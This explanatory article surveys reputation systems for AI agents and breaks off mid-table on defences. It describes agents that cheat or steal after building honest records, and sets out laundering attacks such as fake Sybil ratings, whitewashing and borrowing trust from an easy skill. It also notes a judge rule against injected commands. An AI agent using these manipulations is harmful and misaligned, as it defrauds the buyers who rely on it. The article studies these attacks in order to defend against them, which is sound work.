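# Trust and reputation systems for AI agents, and how reputation is laundered through intermediaries

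## What are trust and reputation systems, and why do AI agents need them?

A reputation system collects evidence about how people, firms or programs behaved in past dealings and turns it into a signal that helps others decide whom to deal with. Seller ratings on shopping sites are a familiar example. Computer scientists have written formal models of trust for software since the 1990s. Hu and Rong (2025) recount this history in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, which compares the grounds on which programs can trust one another. The newest users of reputation systems are AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that plan a task, call other software and hire other agents for part of the work, often agents they have not dealt with before.

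Suppose a battery maker's AI agent needs a report on lithium prices. It is the buyer, the agent or person that chooses another agent for a task and relies on the result. It can hire R, a research agent that has delivered 200 reports, 190 of them good. The report needs price data, which U, a data agent that appeared last week, sells cheaply. Nobody the buyer knows has dealt with U. The buyer could hire U directly, or R could buy U's data and use it in the report. In the second case, U is the source agent, the one that produced the information. R is an intermediary, an agent that passes work, information or endorsements from the source agent to the buyer.

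Before the job, the buyer sees U's price and self-description. The buyer does not know where U gets its figures, whether they are right, or whether U's operator recently swapped the underlying model. If it hires R, it does not know whether R will do the work itself or pass it on.

Only part of this can be checked on delivery. A program can confirm that a file arrived on time and has a price for every trading day. Confirming that the prices are true may mean buying them again elsewhere, and whether R's analysis is any good is partly a matter of opinion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also grades tasks by how easily their results can be checked. Code and formal proofs can be checked automatically, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

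A checked outcome is therefore a different kind of evidence from a rating, which is somebody's report of what happened. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) present Cairn, a working reputation service for agents, and stress that outcomes and ratings need not agree. In their simulations, honest raters score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, while slanderers give all other agents 0 regardless of what they did.

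### Prediction and threat

Trust here means one party's private judgement of how far to rely on an agent for a given task. Reputation is the shared record of an agent's past conduct, or a score computed from it. Tomašev and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between a private threshold and a public history. The buyer may trust R to write reports but not to hold its money, and two buyers may read R's record and decide differently.

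A record's first use is to help the buyer predict how an agent will perform. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) treats one agent's trust in another as a prediction that the service will turn out well. On that view, the purpose of a trust model is to distinguish good agents from bad ones, and any improvement in their behaviour is a side effect.

The side effect can be large, because a bad record reduces future business. Suppose U earns 2 cents a sale and expects 10,000 more sales. If fake data has a 50% chance of being exposed, and exposure would lose U a quarter of those sales, then faking costs U an expected 0.5 × 2,500 × $0.02 = $25, and isn't worthwhile if it saves less than that. This holds only if some customer notices and reports the fake, and if the report stays attached to U. An operator can escape the loss by dropping a name with a bad record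 and returning under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Customers then also can't use past behavior to predict what the operator will do, because the new name has no history.

The buyer has never dealt with U, so its own experience can't help it predict U's behavior or threaten U with consequences. Chard and colleagues describe an agent that assembles a dataset of candidate superconductors. It queries a materials database, pulls metadata from a preprint aggregator, calls a unit converter on a volunteer-run server and executes generated code in a sandbox. All four services may be new to it, though many other agents have used them. Marketplaces list millions of skills and thousands of tool servers, so no agent can try more than a small fraction of them. If agents pool their experience, each one doesn't have to relearn what others already know, and they can check one customer's report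 against another's.

A trust graph is a network whose nodes are agents and whose weighted links record who rated, paid or endorsed whom. A strong link runs from the buyer to R, and once R buys from U, another runs from R to U. The trust topology is the shape of the graph, meaning who links to whom, how strongly and through whom. It matters as much as any single score here, because the buyer's only path to U runs through R.

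### The steps of a reputation system

A trust and reputation system has to identify the agent, record its dealings, collect ratings, compute a score and act on that score, in that order. Cairn is a useful example because its designers had to decide how each step would work for AI agents specifically.

Identification comes first because ratings of U are useful only if they are all recorded under one identifier. Cairn strips superficial differences from web addresses, so two requests to one service that differ only in record number or sort order count towards the same entity. Merging too many addresses would let a bad service share a good one's score, while merging too few would split one service into several entries that each look new.

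Something must then observe the interaction itself. An add-on for the coding assistant Claude Code monitors each web search and tool call, and sends the call and an excerpt of the result to a small language model for evaluation.

That judge produces a rating, which consists of a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight for the strength of the evidence (1.0 for direct use, 0.5 for inspection alone). Rating this way requires almost no resources, but the judge reads text that the rated party wrote, which can contain instructions aimed at the judge. Under Cairn's scoring guide, the judge must therefore give 0 to any content written to issue commands.

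Cairn records ratings in an append-only log, computes each agent's score from the log, and reports a confidence level with the score. U has no ratings, so it has a score of 0.5 with zero confidence, which means "no signal". An agent with a long, mixed record may also score near 0.5, but with high confidence, and a buyer should treat the two differently.

A buyer can act on the score by choosing the top-ranked agent, capping the size of the job, paying for a second check or refusing to deal. That choice affects what evidence is added to the record. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that always answer wrongly and measured how well the scores exposed them. They used F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed liars and false accusations. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they picked in proportion to score. It fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with partners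 above a fixed score and confidence, because low-rated agents got no work and no new evidence against them was recorded. If every buyer applied such a threshold, none would ever learn whether U's data are sound.

### How agents find, message and pay each other

The infrastructure for these dealings is recent. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, in November 2024, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025). Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find and message each other, followed in April 2025. Each A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable file that lists its identity, skills and contact details. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, according to *A2A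 v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare). Adoption remains patchy, at 5 of 22 AI firms according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026).

Buyers using A2A still lack much of the information they need to judge an agent. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the cloud data company Eon report that A2A carried too little provenance (the record of where an output came from and who handled it) in their deployment for a second person to check an answer.

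The most visible payment protocol is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, describes how it works. The buyer's software requests a resource, and the server replies with a price and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The software then repeats the request with a signed authorisation. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain, usually in a digital token pegged to the dollar.

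*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected in August 2026 to count 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. In total, 16,892 buyers paid 84,314 sellers $639,049, or about 5.5 cents per payment. Agents use payments this small to buy fresh web data, answers from stronger models and security checks of code, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

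These counts overstate trade between strangers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days and found that 85% stayed within a single wallet or a cluster of linked wallets. Facilitators pay the network fees, about $355,583 for the whole series, so a party can inflate its activity almost for free. Hodge started with $25.6 million of payments that remained after screens for self-dealing and bulk flows, and estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that amount, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The stricter estimate may be too low, because it excludes agents that repeatedly buy one service at one price. By either estimate the market is small, and a long list of payments to U would not establish that U has many independent customers.

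Sellers commonly withhold the goods until payment settles, so the buyer bears the risk. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites an unaudited figure of over $3 million in deals between agents on one platform with neither escrow nor verification.

### What else could the buyer rely on?

Reputation competes with other grounds for trust. Hu and Rong distinguish six, and the lithium example gives each a concrete form.

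| Ground for trust | What it could offer the buyer of U's data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | U's own card promises accurate daily prices | Nobody has checked the promise |
| Brief | A certifier's signed credential names U's operator and its licence | Only as good as the certifier, and may lag behind U's conduct |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that U ran the agreed computation | Costly, and needs a task with an exact specification |
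| Stake | A deposit that U forfeits if its data prove false | Someone must detect and establish the fault |
| Reputation | Earlier customers' ratings of U | Slow to build, empty for newcomers, open to collusion |
| Constraint | Software that reads U's file and gives U no access to anything else | Limits the damage without showing whether the data are true |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They would require proofs and stakes for actions that can do serious harm, and use reputation to rank candidates and decide how often to run extra checks, but never to waive a basic safeguard. Their design has four tiers. Public queries rely on claims and credentials, while small reversible payments also require modest deposits and a low reputation threshold. High-stakes actions require proofs or validation by several parties, and safety-critical actions require every mechanism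 plus human approval. They limit the role of reputation because it is a lagging indicator. It cannot prevent a first catastrophe, and an agent can behave well on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one.

The comparison is based on protocol documents and earlier literature, not an experiment, so the ranking is a design judgement. It is persuasive for large transfers but less so for U's price file. A proof can establish that U ran the agreed query, but not that the prices in the database are correct. A formal dispute would also cost more than the data, which sells for a few cents a purchase. Ratings are cheap enough for purchases this small and can cover qualities that no proof captures, so buyers are likely to rely on them despite their weaknesses.

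The protocols mostly leave that choice to whoever deploys them. Hu and Rong read A2A as relying on claims and constraints, with connection-level credentials but no common system of reputation, stake or proof. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains that x402 helps an agent pay, while registries such as those of ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, help the other side decide whom to trust.

### Trust without the record to match

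A score that brings in business is worth acquiring by other means than good work. Reputation laundering is gaining trust that one's own relevant record does not justify, by routing it through a record, name or agent that others already trust. U has several routes to unearned trust:

- It can build a spotless record on an easy skill, such as translation, and sell price data on the strength of it.
- Its operator can buy the name of an agent with a long good history and run U behind it.
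- Its operator can create Sybil identities, many accounts under one party's control that pose as independent customers, and have them praise U.
- It can obtain an endorsement from R, so that buyers who trust R's research also trust R's word about U.
- It can sell its data to R, which delivers them inside its own report, so that the buyer judges U's figures by R's 190 good reports; this is output laundering.

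## How is a score computed from an agent's own record?

The simplest score is the mean. R delivered 190 good reports out of 200, so its mean is 0.95. But the mean doesn't account for the length of the record. A buyer that ranked agents by mean would hire a newcomer with 2 good jobs out of 2 (mean 1.0) over an agent with 18 out of 20 (mean 0.9), even though an agent that does only half its jobs well has a one in four chance of getting its first two right.

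### Counting good and bad jobs

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a correction that many later systems have adopted. An agent with r good jobs and s bad ones receives the score

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to every record. The established agent now scores 19/22 = 0.864 and the newcomer 3/4 = 0.75, so their order reverses.

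Suppose an agent has a fixed but unknown chance p of doing a job well, and that before seeing any evidence the buyer considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After r good and s bad jobs, the buyer's beliefs about p follow a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The score is the mean of that distribution, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). The counts can be fractional, so a half-satisfied customer can add 0.5 to each.

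Designers can choose a different number of imaginary jobs. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores the notes coding agents save for one another. It adds ten imaginary votes to the real votes from agents and three to those from humans, with half of the imaginary votes favourable. A note that starts at 7.0 out of 10 rises only to 7.71 after three agents and one human all vote for it. But honest newcomers also rise slowly. An agent needs 8 flawless jobs to reach 0.9 with two imaginary jobs, and 40 with ten.

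### Stating uncertainty separately

Like Cairn's confidence level, subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs that Jøsang developed, separates an unrated agent from one with a mixed record. It replaces the single number with an "opinion" made up of three. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, gives them as

- belief: b = r / (r + s + 2)
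- disbelief: d = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) always add up to 1. The Beta score equals b + u/2, so it splits the uncertainty evenly between good and bad.

| Record | Good | Bad | Mean | Beta score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 190 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.010 |
| Established agent | 18 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.864 | 0.091 |
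| Newcomer | 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Mixed record | 10 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| U | 0 | 0 | none | 0.500 | 1.000 |

An even split is not always sensible. In Jøsang's *Belief Calculus*, an opinion also has a base rate, the probability one would assign without any evidence, and the expected value becomes b plus the base rate times u. If 80% of jobs in a market turn out well, the newcomer's score is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. If only 30% do, it is 0.65. The simulated labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses a community base rate of this kind.

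Uncertainty here depends only on the amount of evidence. Twenty ratings from accounts that U's operator controls would reduce U's uncertainty from 1 to 0.091, just as twenty ratings from real customers would.

### How few ratings move a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with mean m, and somebody wants to lift the mean to a threshold t by adding k ratings at the maximum, max. The new mean is (n·m + k·max) / (n + k). Setting this to at least t and solving for k gives

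k ≥ n(t − m) / (max − t), rounded up

If two agents each have a mean rating of 80 out of 100 and the threshold is 90, the one with 10 ratings needs 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10 more top ratings to reach it, while the one with 2 ratings needs only 2. The number needed is proportional to the length of the record, so short records are the easiest to inflate. It also rises steeply near the top of the scale, since lifting the ten-rating agent to 99 would take 190 top ratings.

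*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the ERC-8004 registries, where filing a rating typically costs a few cents or less. The attack is even easier there because the registries do not restrict ratings to a fixed scale. A single rating of 190 would raise the ten-rating agent's score from 80 to 90.

The Beta score is a mean over n + 2 ratings, so the same formula applies to it. U has no history and a score of 0.5. Eight invented good jobs would raise that to 0.9, above the score of the honest agent with 18 good jobs out of 20. The imaginary jobs keep buyers from reading too much into a short record, but someone who can fabricate ratings needs only a small, fixed number of extra ones to offset them.

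The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is more robust than the mean. Statisticians measure this robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of manipulated ratings that can push the result to any value. As the number of ratings grows, the mean's breakdown point approaches 0, because one sufficiently extreme rating is always enough, while the median's approaches 50%.

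In *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009) measured how many added five-star ratings it took to change a hotel's rank, using the 100 most-reviewed hotels in each of four cities. In Las Vegas, it took about 5 on average when they ranked hotels by mean rating and 41 when they ranked them by median. In Sydney, where hotels had far fewer reviews, it took about 2 with the mean and 4 with the median.

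The median also gives honest raters less reason to exaggerate. Garcin and colleagues give the example of a product with five ratings and a mean of 4, and a customer who thinks it deserves 3. An honest 3 would lower the mean to 3.83, while an exaggerated 1 would lower it to 3.5, closer to what the customer wants. With a median, a rating of 1 has the same effect as any other rating below the middle.

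A few ratings can still shift a score modestly even if it has a high breakdown point. Suppose five customers rate an agent 70 and five rate it 90, so the mean and median are both 80. Raising the mean to 90 takes ten top ratings, while raising the median to 90 takes only one. The median is also nearly useless when jobs are rated only good or bad, because an agent with 11 good jobs out of 20 has the same median as one with 20 out of 20. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme ratings before averaging. They also recommend forcing ratings into a fixed range and limiting how much any one reviewer can contribute.

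How robust a score should be depends on its purpose. Garcin and colleagues concede that if the aim is to encourage good conduct, it may be better to let raters move the ranking easily. A median that barely reacts to a run of complaints does little to deter bad conduct.

### Discounting old ratings and doubtful raters

The Beta formula assumes that an agent's chance of doing a job well never changes. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new rating, the system multiplies the old totals of good and bad ratings by λ. They illustrate it with an agent that receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. After the first ten bad ratings, the agent still scores 0.70 if λ is 1 (no forgetting), but 0.36 if λ is 0.9.

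Forgetting old ratings also limits how high an agent can score. With λ at 0.9, the total weight of a record can never exceed 10 ratings, so even a flawless agent cannot score above 11/12, or 0.917. Forgetting makes manipulation easier too. When Garcin and colleagues gave recent hotel reviews more weight, about two five-star ratings were enough to change a hotel's rank.

Systems differ in how they score idle agents. In Cairn, evidence loses half its weight every three days. If R had 190 good and 10 bad ratings today and received no more, its estimated success rate would fall from 0.95 to 0.54 in 30 days. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, instead shrinks both Beta parameters in the same proportion, so the expected score stays the same while the effective number of ratings falls. This seems to describe an idle agent better, since inactivity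 is not evidence of worse work, but it is only useful if buyers look at the uncertainty as well as the score.

Ratings also differ in who gave them, so Jøsang and Ismail discount each report by the buyer's opinion of the rater. They multiply the report's belief and disbelief by the buyer's belief in the rater, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. Suppose a rater reports two good jobs by U, which gives an opinion with belief 0.5 and uncertainty 0.5. If the buyer's belief in the rater is 0.818, the belief in U becomes 0.409 and the uncertainty 0.591, for a score of 0.70 instead of 0.75. If the rater has no record, the report has no effect and U's score stays at 0.5. Praise from a known liar also has no effect, and doesn't count as evidence that U is bad.

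This removes the influence of new accounts, but an agent can do good work and still rate others dishonestly, so its record as a seller is a poor guide to its honesty as a rater. The method also assumes that reports are independent. If ten raters are repeating one customer's story, adding up their reports counts the same evidence ten times.

### How strictly somebody checked the work

All these formulas count a job as good if it was recorded as good, even when the record is wrong. Suppose an automatic test passes every good piece of code and also 80% of the bad ones. An agent that does only half its jobs well would pass 90% of the time. After 500 jobs, its Beta score would be about 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.004. More jobs would make the buyer more confident in that score, even though the agent's true success rate is 0.50.

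Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a design that records how each job was checked. It has three layers, so that engineers can change one without rebuilding the others:

- In the task layer, a customer specifies the job and how to check it, an agent does the work and verifiers assess the result.
- The reputation layer collects the evidence, computes scores and uses them to decide who gets work, what access they have and how closely to check them.
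- The storage layer keeps bulky records in ordinary storage and puts cryptographic fingerprints of them on a blockchain, so that no operator can quietly alter or delete them.

Each completed check produces a record of the agent, task, method of checking, outcome, time and any later dispute or penalty. The record also includes a "strength" rank for the method. Automatically analyzing code without running it ranks below running tests, which ranks below having an expert try to break the code.

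*AgentReputation* gives the example of choosing an agent for a security audit of a financial contract that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, checked by automated tests, and 10 security audits, checked by scanners. The second has completed 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts reviewed those audits by hand. A single pooled score would favour the first candidate. *AgentReputation* keeps a separate record for each type of work and gives more weight to the stricter reviews, so it favours the second. It would either reject the first candidate or require a larger deposit from it.

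Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice. Chishti and colleagues present an illustrative scenario, with no implementation or experiment. They also leave open how to measure strength, which the weighting depends on. Ranking an expert review above a test run isn't enough to compute a score, because the review could count for two test runs or two hundred. Cairn has a similar problem and sets its evidence weights by fiat. The right weight would depend on how often each method passes bad work, which someone could estimate by rechecking a random sample of jobs more thoroughly.

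### Small honest jobs, then a large theft

An accurate record of past jobs can still mislead if the next job is much larger. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

U could do the same at little cost. Suppose it sells 100 accurate price files at 5 cents each, then takes $500 for a large dataset and delivers nothing. Its Beta score is 0.990 before the theft and 0.981 after it, because the formula counts the theft as one bad job among 101.

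Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to weight each rating by the value of the transaction. If one dollar counts as one job, U's honest sales count as 5 good jobs, and its score is 6/7, or 0.857, before the theft and 6/507, or 0.012, afterwards. The lower score would warn later customers, but the victim might still have trusted a score of 0.857. The unit is also arbitrary. If one cent counts as one job, U scores 0.998 before the theft. A buyer can avoid this problem by using the job on offer as the unit. For a $500 job, U's $5 of honest sales count as a hundredth of a job, so U scores 0.502, about the same as an agent with no record.

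Value weighting also gives cheats a reason to fake large sales between their own wallets instead of many small ones, so the weights are informative only when the customers are independent of the seller.

A stricter remedy is to limit the size of the jobs an agent can accept. Kerr (2007), in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, proposes "trunits", units of trust that a seller gains by delivering honestly and loses by cheating. A seller needs enough trunits to cover each transaction, so U could not make the $500 sale with a small balance.

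A change in an agent's behaviour is easier to detect when the agent keeps trading. Prost recommends comparing an agent's recent conduct with its long-term record. When Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period. Those agents kept answering requests after they turned bad, so the system had time to collect evidence, which it would not have with an agent that steals once and disappears.

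A better reputation can make theft more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. A stronger record brings the agent more business, which raises both the future income it would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal. The paper proves that temptation rises with reputation when the amount available to steal grows fast enough relative to that future income. This result is theoretical, and it is unknown how often real markets meet its conditions.

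An agent could be required to post a deposit that grows with the value of the work and that it forfeits if it cheats. Suppose an agent could steal everything entrusted to it, would earn 10% of that value as a fee for being honest, and could restart for free. A deposit of 90% would cancel the immediate gain from theft, leaving aside the costs of doing the work and of tying up the deposit. The deposit could be smaller if the agent also stood to lose future business. But an honest agent has to lock up the same money, so the deposit makes honest work less profitable too.

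## Can a record earned on one skill buy trust on another?

Suppose U has converted currencies 100 times without an error and now offers lithium prices. A buyer that keeps one score per agent would count all 100 conversions as evidence about U's prices. A buyer that keeps a separate score for each type of work, as *AgentReputation* proposes, would ignore them and treat U as an agent with no record. The buyer should probably give the conversions some weight, but less than it would give a record on prices, since an agent that handles numbers carefully in one job may well do so in another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies how much evidence a buyer should carry over from one skill to another, and how an attacker can exploit a buyer that does so. In the paper's notation, R(i | k) is skill-conditional trust, the trust to place in agent i on a job that needs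 skill k.

### What one score wastes and many scores lack

A buyer that sends every job to the agent with the best overall score never hires an agent that is mediocre overall but the best at one thing. The same problem arises in human labour markets. *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets* (Kokkodis and Ipeirotis, 2016) used over a million completed tasks from the freelancing site oDesk to predict how well a worker would do the next one. Models that used feedback by job category were up to 25% more accurate than simple feedback scores. *Dynamic, Multidimensional, and Skillset-Specific Reputation Systems for Online Work* (Kokkodis, 2021) found, on 58,459 tasks from a large online labour market, that scores specific to a set of skills were also better at identifying workers likely to underperform. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) applies the idea to networks of agents, with a separate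 score for each topic.

AI models specialise too. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same 294 questions of seven types. Each model answered every question twice and got credit only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right. Giving each type of question to the model that did best on it raised the total to 266, and choosing perfectly for each question would have raised it to 274. Some of the 21 extra answers may be luck, because Lee used the same questions to choose the best model for each type and to score it.

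Separate scores have the opposite problem, too little data. An agent that has done 20 jobs spread evenly over ten skills has two jobs on each. In subjective logic, the uncertainty is 0.091 for its overall record and 0.5 for its record on each skill. A buyer that compares many such agents on one skill will often pick the luckiest.

How well a record on one skill can stand in for a record on another depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.916 between scores on two exam subjects across 4,272 language models. About 98% of those models were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models, so agents built independently may be less alike. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of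 0.66 between tasks across 45 models. After adjusting for each model's general ability, the average falls to 0.09, though it is 0.38 for tasks that draw on the same family of abilities. A good record on one skill is therefore decent evidence that an agent is capable in general, but weak evidence that it is especially good at another skill, unless the two are closely related.

### Borrowing evidence from related skills

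Xia and Wang estimate an agent's ability on a skill with a weighted average of its results on all skills:

τ(i,k) = Σ W(k,k′) · n(i,k′) · o(i,k′) / Σ W(k,k′) · n(i,k′)

Both sums run over every skill k′. Here n(i,k′) is the number of jobs agent i has done on skill k′, and o(i,k′) is its average result on them, from 0 to 1. The weight W(k,k′) sets how much a job on k′ counts when the buyer wants to know about k. A job on k itself always has a weight of 1. The weights for other skills can follow four rules:

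- **Separate scores:** jobs on other skills have a weight of 0.
- **One overall score:** jobs on every skill have a weight of 1.
- **Fixed pooling:** jobs on related skills have a weight of β, the coupling strength, which lies between 0 and 1. Jobs on unrelated skills have a weight of 0.
- **Adaptive pooling:** the weight is β times the correlation between the two skills across agents, or 0 if that correlation is negative.

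Take an agent that has done two price jobs, one of them good, and 40 currency conversions, 36 of them good. With fixed pooling and β at 0.1, its estimate for price data is

(2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 40 × 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 × 40) = 4.6/6 = 0.77

The 40 conversions count as much as four price jobs. The estimate would be 0.5 if β were 0 and 0.88 if β were 1.

The buyer then hires the agent with the highest estimate. Routing regret measures how much worse that agent really is than the best one available, averaged over the K skills:

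Regret = (1/K) Σ [max θ(i,k) − θ(a,k)]

θ(i,k) is agent i's true ability on skill k, the maximum is over all agents, and a is the agent the buyer hired for that skill. If the best agent has an ability of 0.9 and the buyer hires one with 0.7, the regret on that skill is 0.2.

Xia and Wang used a simulation because true ability is known only in a simulation. They ran 500 trials for each setting, with 12 agents and four skills split into two groups of related skills. Pooling helped most when agents differed widely, each had done only one job per skill, and related skills were strongly correlated. Under those conditions, regret was 0.107 with fixed pooling and 0.176 with separate scores.

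All three conditions matter. If agents hardly differ in what they are good at, one overall score is enough. If each agent has a long record on every skill, separate scores are already accurate. If skills are unrelated, evidence from one skill only adds noise to the score on another, and fixed pooling did worse than not pooling by 0.018. Adaptive pooling avoided that loss because its weights shrank towards zero along with the correlations.

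In a related simulation, raising β to 0.1 cut regret from 0.160 to 0.109, and borrowing more than that added little benefit. Larger values also made it easier for an attacker to win jobs on a skill it lacked, and its success rate rose from 0 to 0.34. Xia and Wang therefore set β to 0.1 for the rest of their work.

### How much real agents gain

Xia and Wang checked whether real agents meet these conditions using AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which builds on AppWorld, describes tasks such as ordering groceries, with programs that check whether the agent left the apps in the right state. Xia and Wang used published logs of 14 agents on the same 168 tasks, 2,352 attempts in all, and ran no models themselves. They labelled each task by its main app, which gave seven skills.

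The best agent varied by app. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo did best on phone tasks, while one agent built on GPT-4o did best on payments and another did best on music. The best overall agent averaged a score of 0.743. Using the best agent for each app raised the average to 0.784, and choosing the best agent for each task in hindsight would have raised it to 0.933.

Xia and Wang turn this comparison into a screening tool, the Conditional Information Value Test (CIVT), which an operator can run on existing logs. It rates a pool of agents GREEN, meaning skill-conditional trust is worth using, if choosing per skill gains at least 0.03, choosing per task in hindsight gains at least 0.05, and no single agent is best at every skill. Otherwise the rating is AMBER, as it was for the harder AppWorld tasks.

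| Tasks | Attempts per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain from choosing per app | CIVT rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 normal tasks | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 | GREEN |
| Difficulty 1 only | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 | GREEN |
| Difficulty 2 only | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 | GREEN |
| Difficulty 3 only | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 | GREEN |
| 380 harder tasks | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 | AMBER |

Xia and Wang infer from the table that the gain rises as the correlation between skills falls. They expect the gain to grow as markets fill with more specialised agents that have shorter records.

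Luck could explain much of this pattern. CIVT picks the best agent for each app and scores it on the same attempts, so an agent that happened to do well on a few phone tasks counts as a phone specialist. If two identical agents each had a 50% chance of passing any task, choosing the better one for each of seven skills, with 24 tasks per skill, would appear to raise the success rate by about 0.036. The measured gain on AppWorld was 0.054. Luck matters more when there are fewer attempts per app, and the three pools with the fewest attempts show the three largest gains.

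In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) warn that ordinary confidence intervals are invalid when the same data are used to select the best model and to test it, and they show how to calculate wider intervals that remain valid. A simpler safeguard would be to choose the specialists using half of the AppWorld tasks and score them on the other half. Until someone does that, the gain of 0.041 is better read as an upper estimate.

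The agents are also old. They run on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder, and the best completed 48.8% of the tasks, according to the public leaderboard *AppWorld Normal*. Lee's results suggest that newer models still have different strengths, but they come from a different set of tasks, so they are weak evidence for the size of the gain on AppWorld today.

### Laundering an easy record

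Pooling gives U a way to sell prices on the strength of its currency conversions. Suppose it has done B conversions with an average result of o, and no price jobs. The direct evidence in the estimator is then zero, and what remains is

τ = (β × B × o + 0) / (β × B + 0) = o

β and B cancel, so if U's conversions were all correct, its estimate for price data is 1.0 whether it did one conversion (0.1/0.1) or 100 (10/10). An honest price agent with 19 good jobs out of 20 and no other record has an estimate of 0.95, so the buyer hires U.

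A small β does not help because β only sets how much borrowed evidence counts relative to direct evidence. U has no direct evidence, so borrowed evidence determines the whole estimate, however small its weight.

Xia and Wang tested this on the AppWorld logs by adding an attacker with a perfect record on a note-taking app and no record on phone tasks. They chose these two skills because a careful designer would want to pool them. Honest agents' results on the two skills had a correlation of 0.861, and CIVT rated the pair GREEN, with a gain of 0.19 from choosing per skill. The attacker got the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94, meaning the buyer lost nearly everything a good agent would have delivered on those tasks. The regret figure appears to cover phone tasks alone, since the best agents for each app average only 0.784 over all seven apps.

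The attack also worked as whitewashing, with eight note-taking jobs on the new identity, and as a Sybil attack, with 24 such jobs split among up to six identities. It didn't work when the attacker had also failed some phone tasks, because those failures lowered its estimate.

The attack can also mislead the operator. A perfect note-taking record raises the attacker's overall average, so the attacker becomes the benchmark against which CIVT measures the gain from choosing per skill. With the attacker included, the measured gain fell from +0.19 to −0.06. An operator who saw the negative result would conclude that skill-conditional trust does harm and might go back to a single score, which also counts the easy jobs.

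The attack doesn't require a false record. U did convert the currencies correctly, so a signed and verified log of its work would support the attack. A seller who builds a reputation on small sales and then cheats on a large one also relies on a true record. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated such sellers and found that they earned 126% of an honest seller's profit under the Beta system, but only 35% under Kerr's trunits, which scale with the value of each sale. Trunits work because every sale has a price. No comparable unit exists for converting note-taking jobs into phone jobs, and a correlation between the two skills among honest agents can't be used to convert an attacker's record.

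### Refusing to borrow without direct evidence

Xia and Wang compared four defences against this attack, all with β at 0.1.

| Defence | What it does | Regret under attack | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-evidence gate | Allows no borrowing for an agent with no jobs on the target skill | 0 | The attacker has no other evidence |
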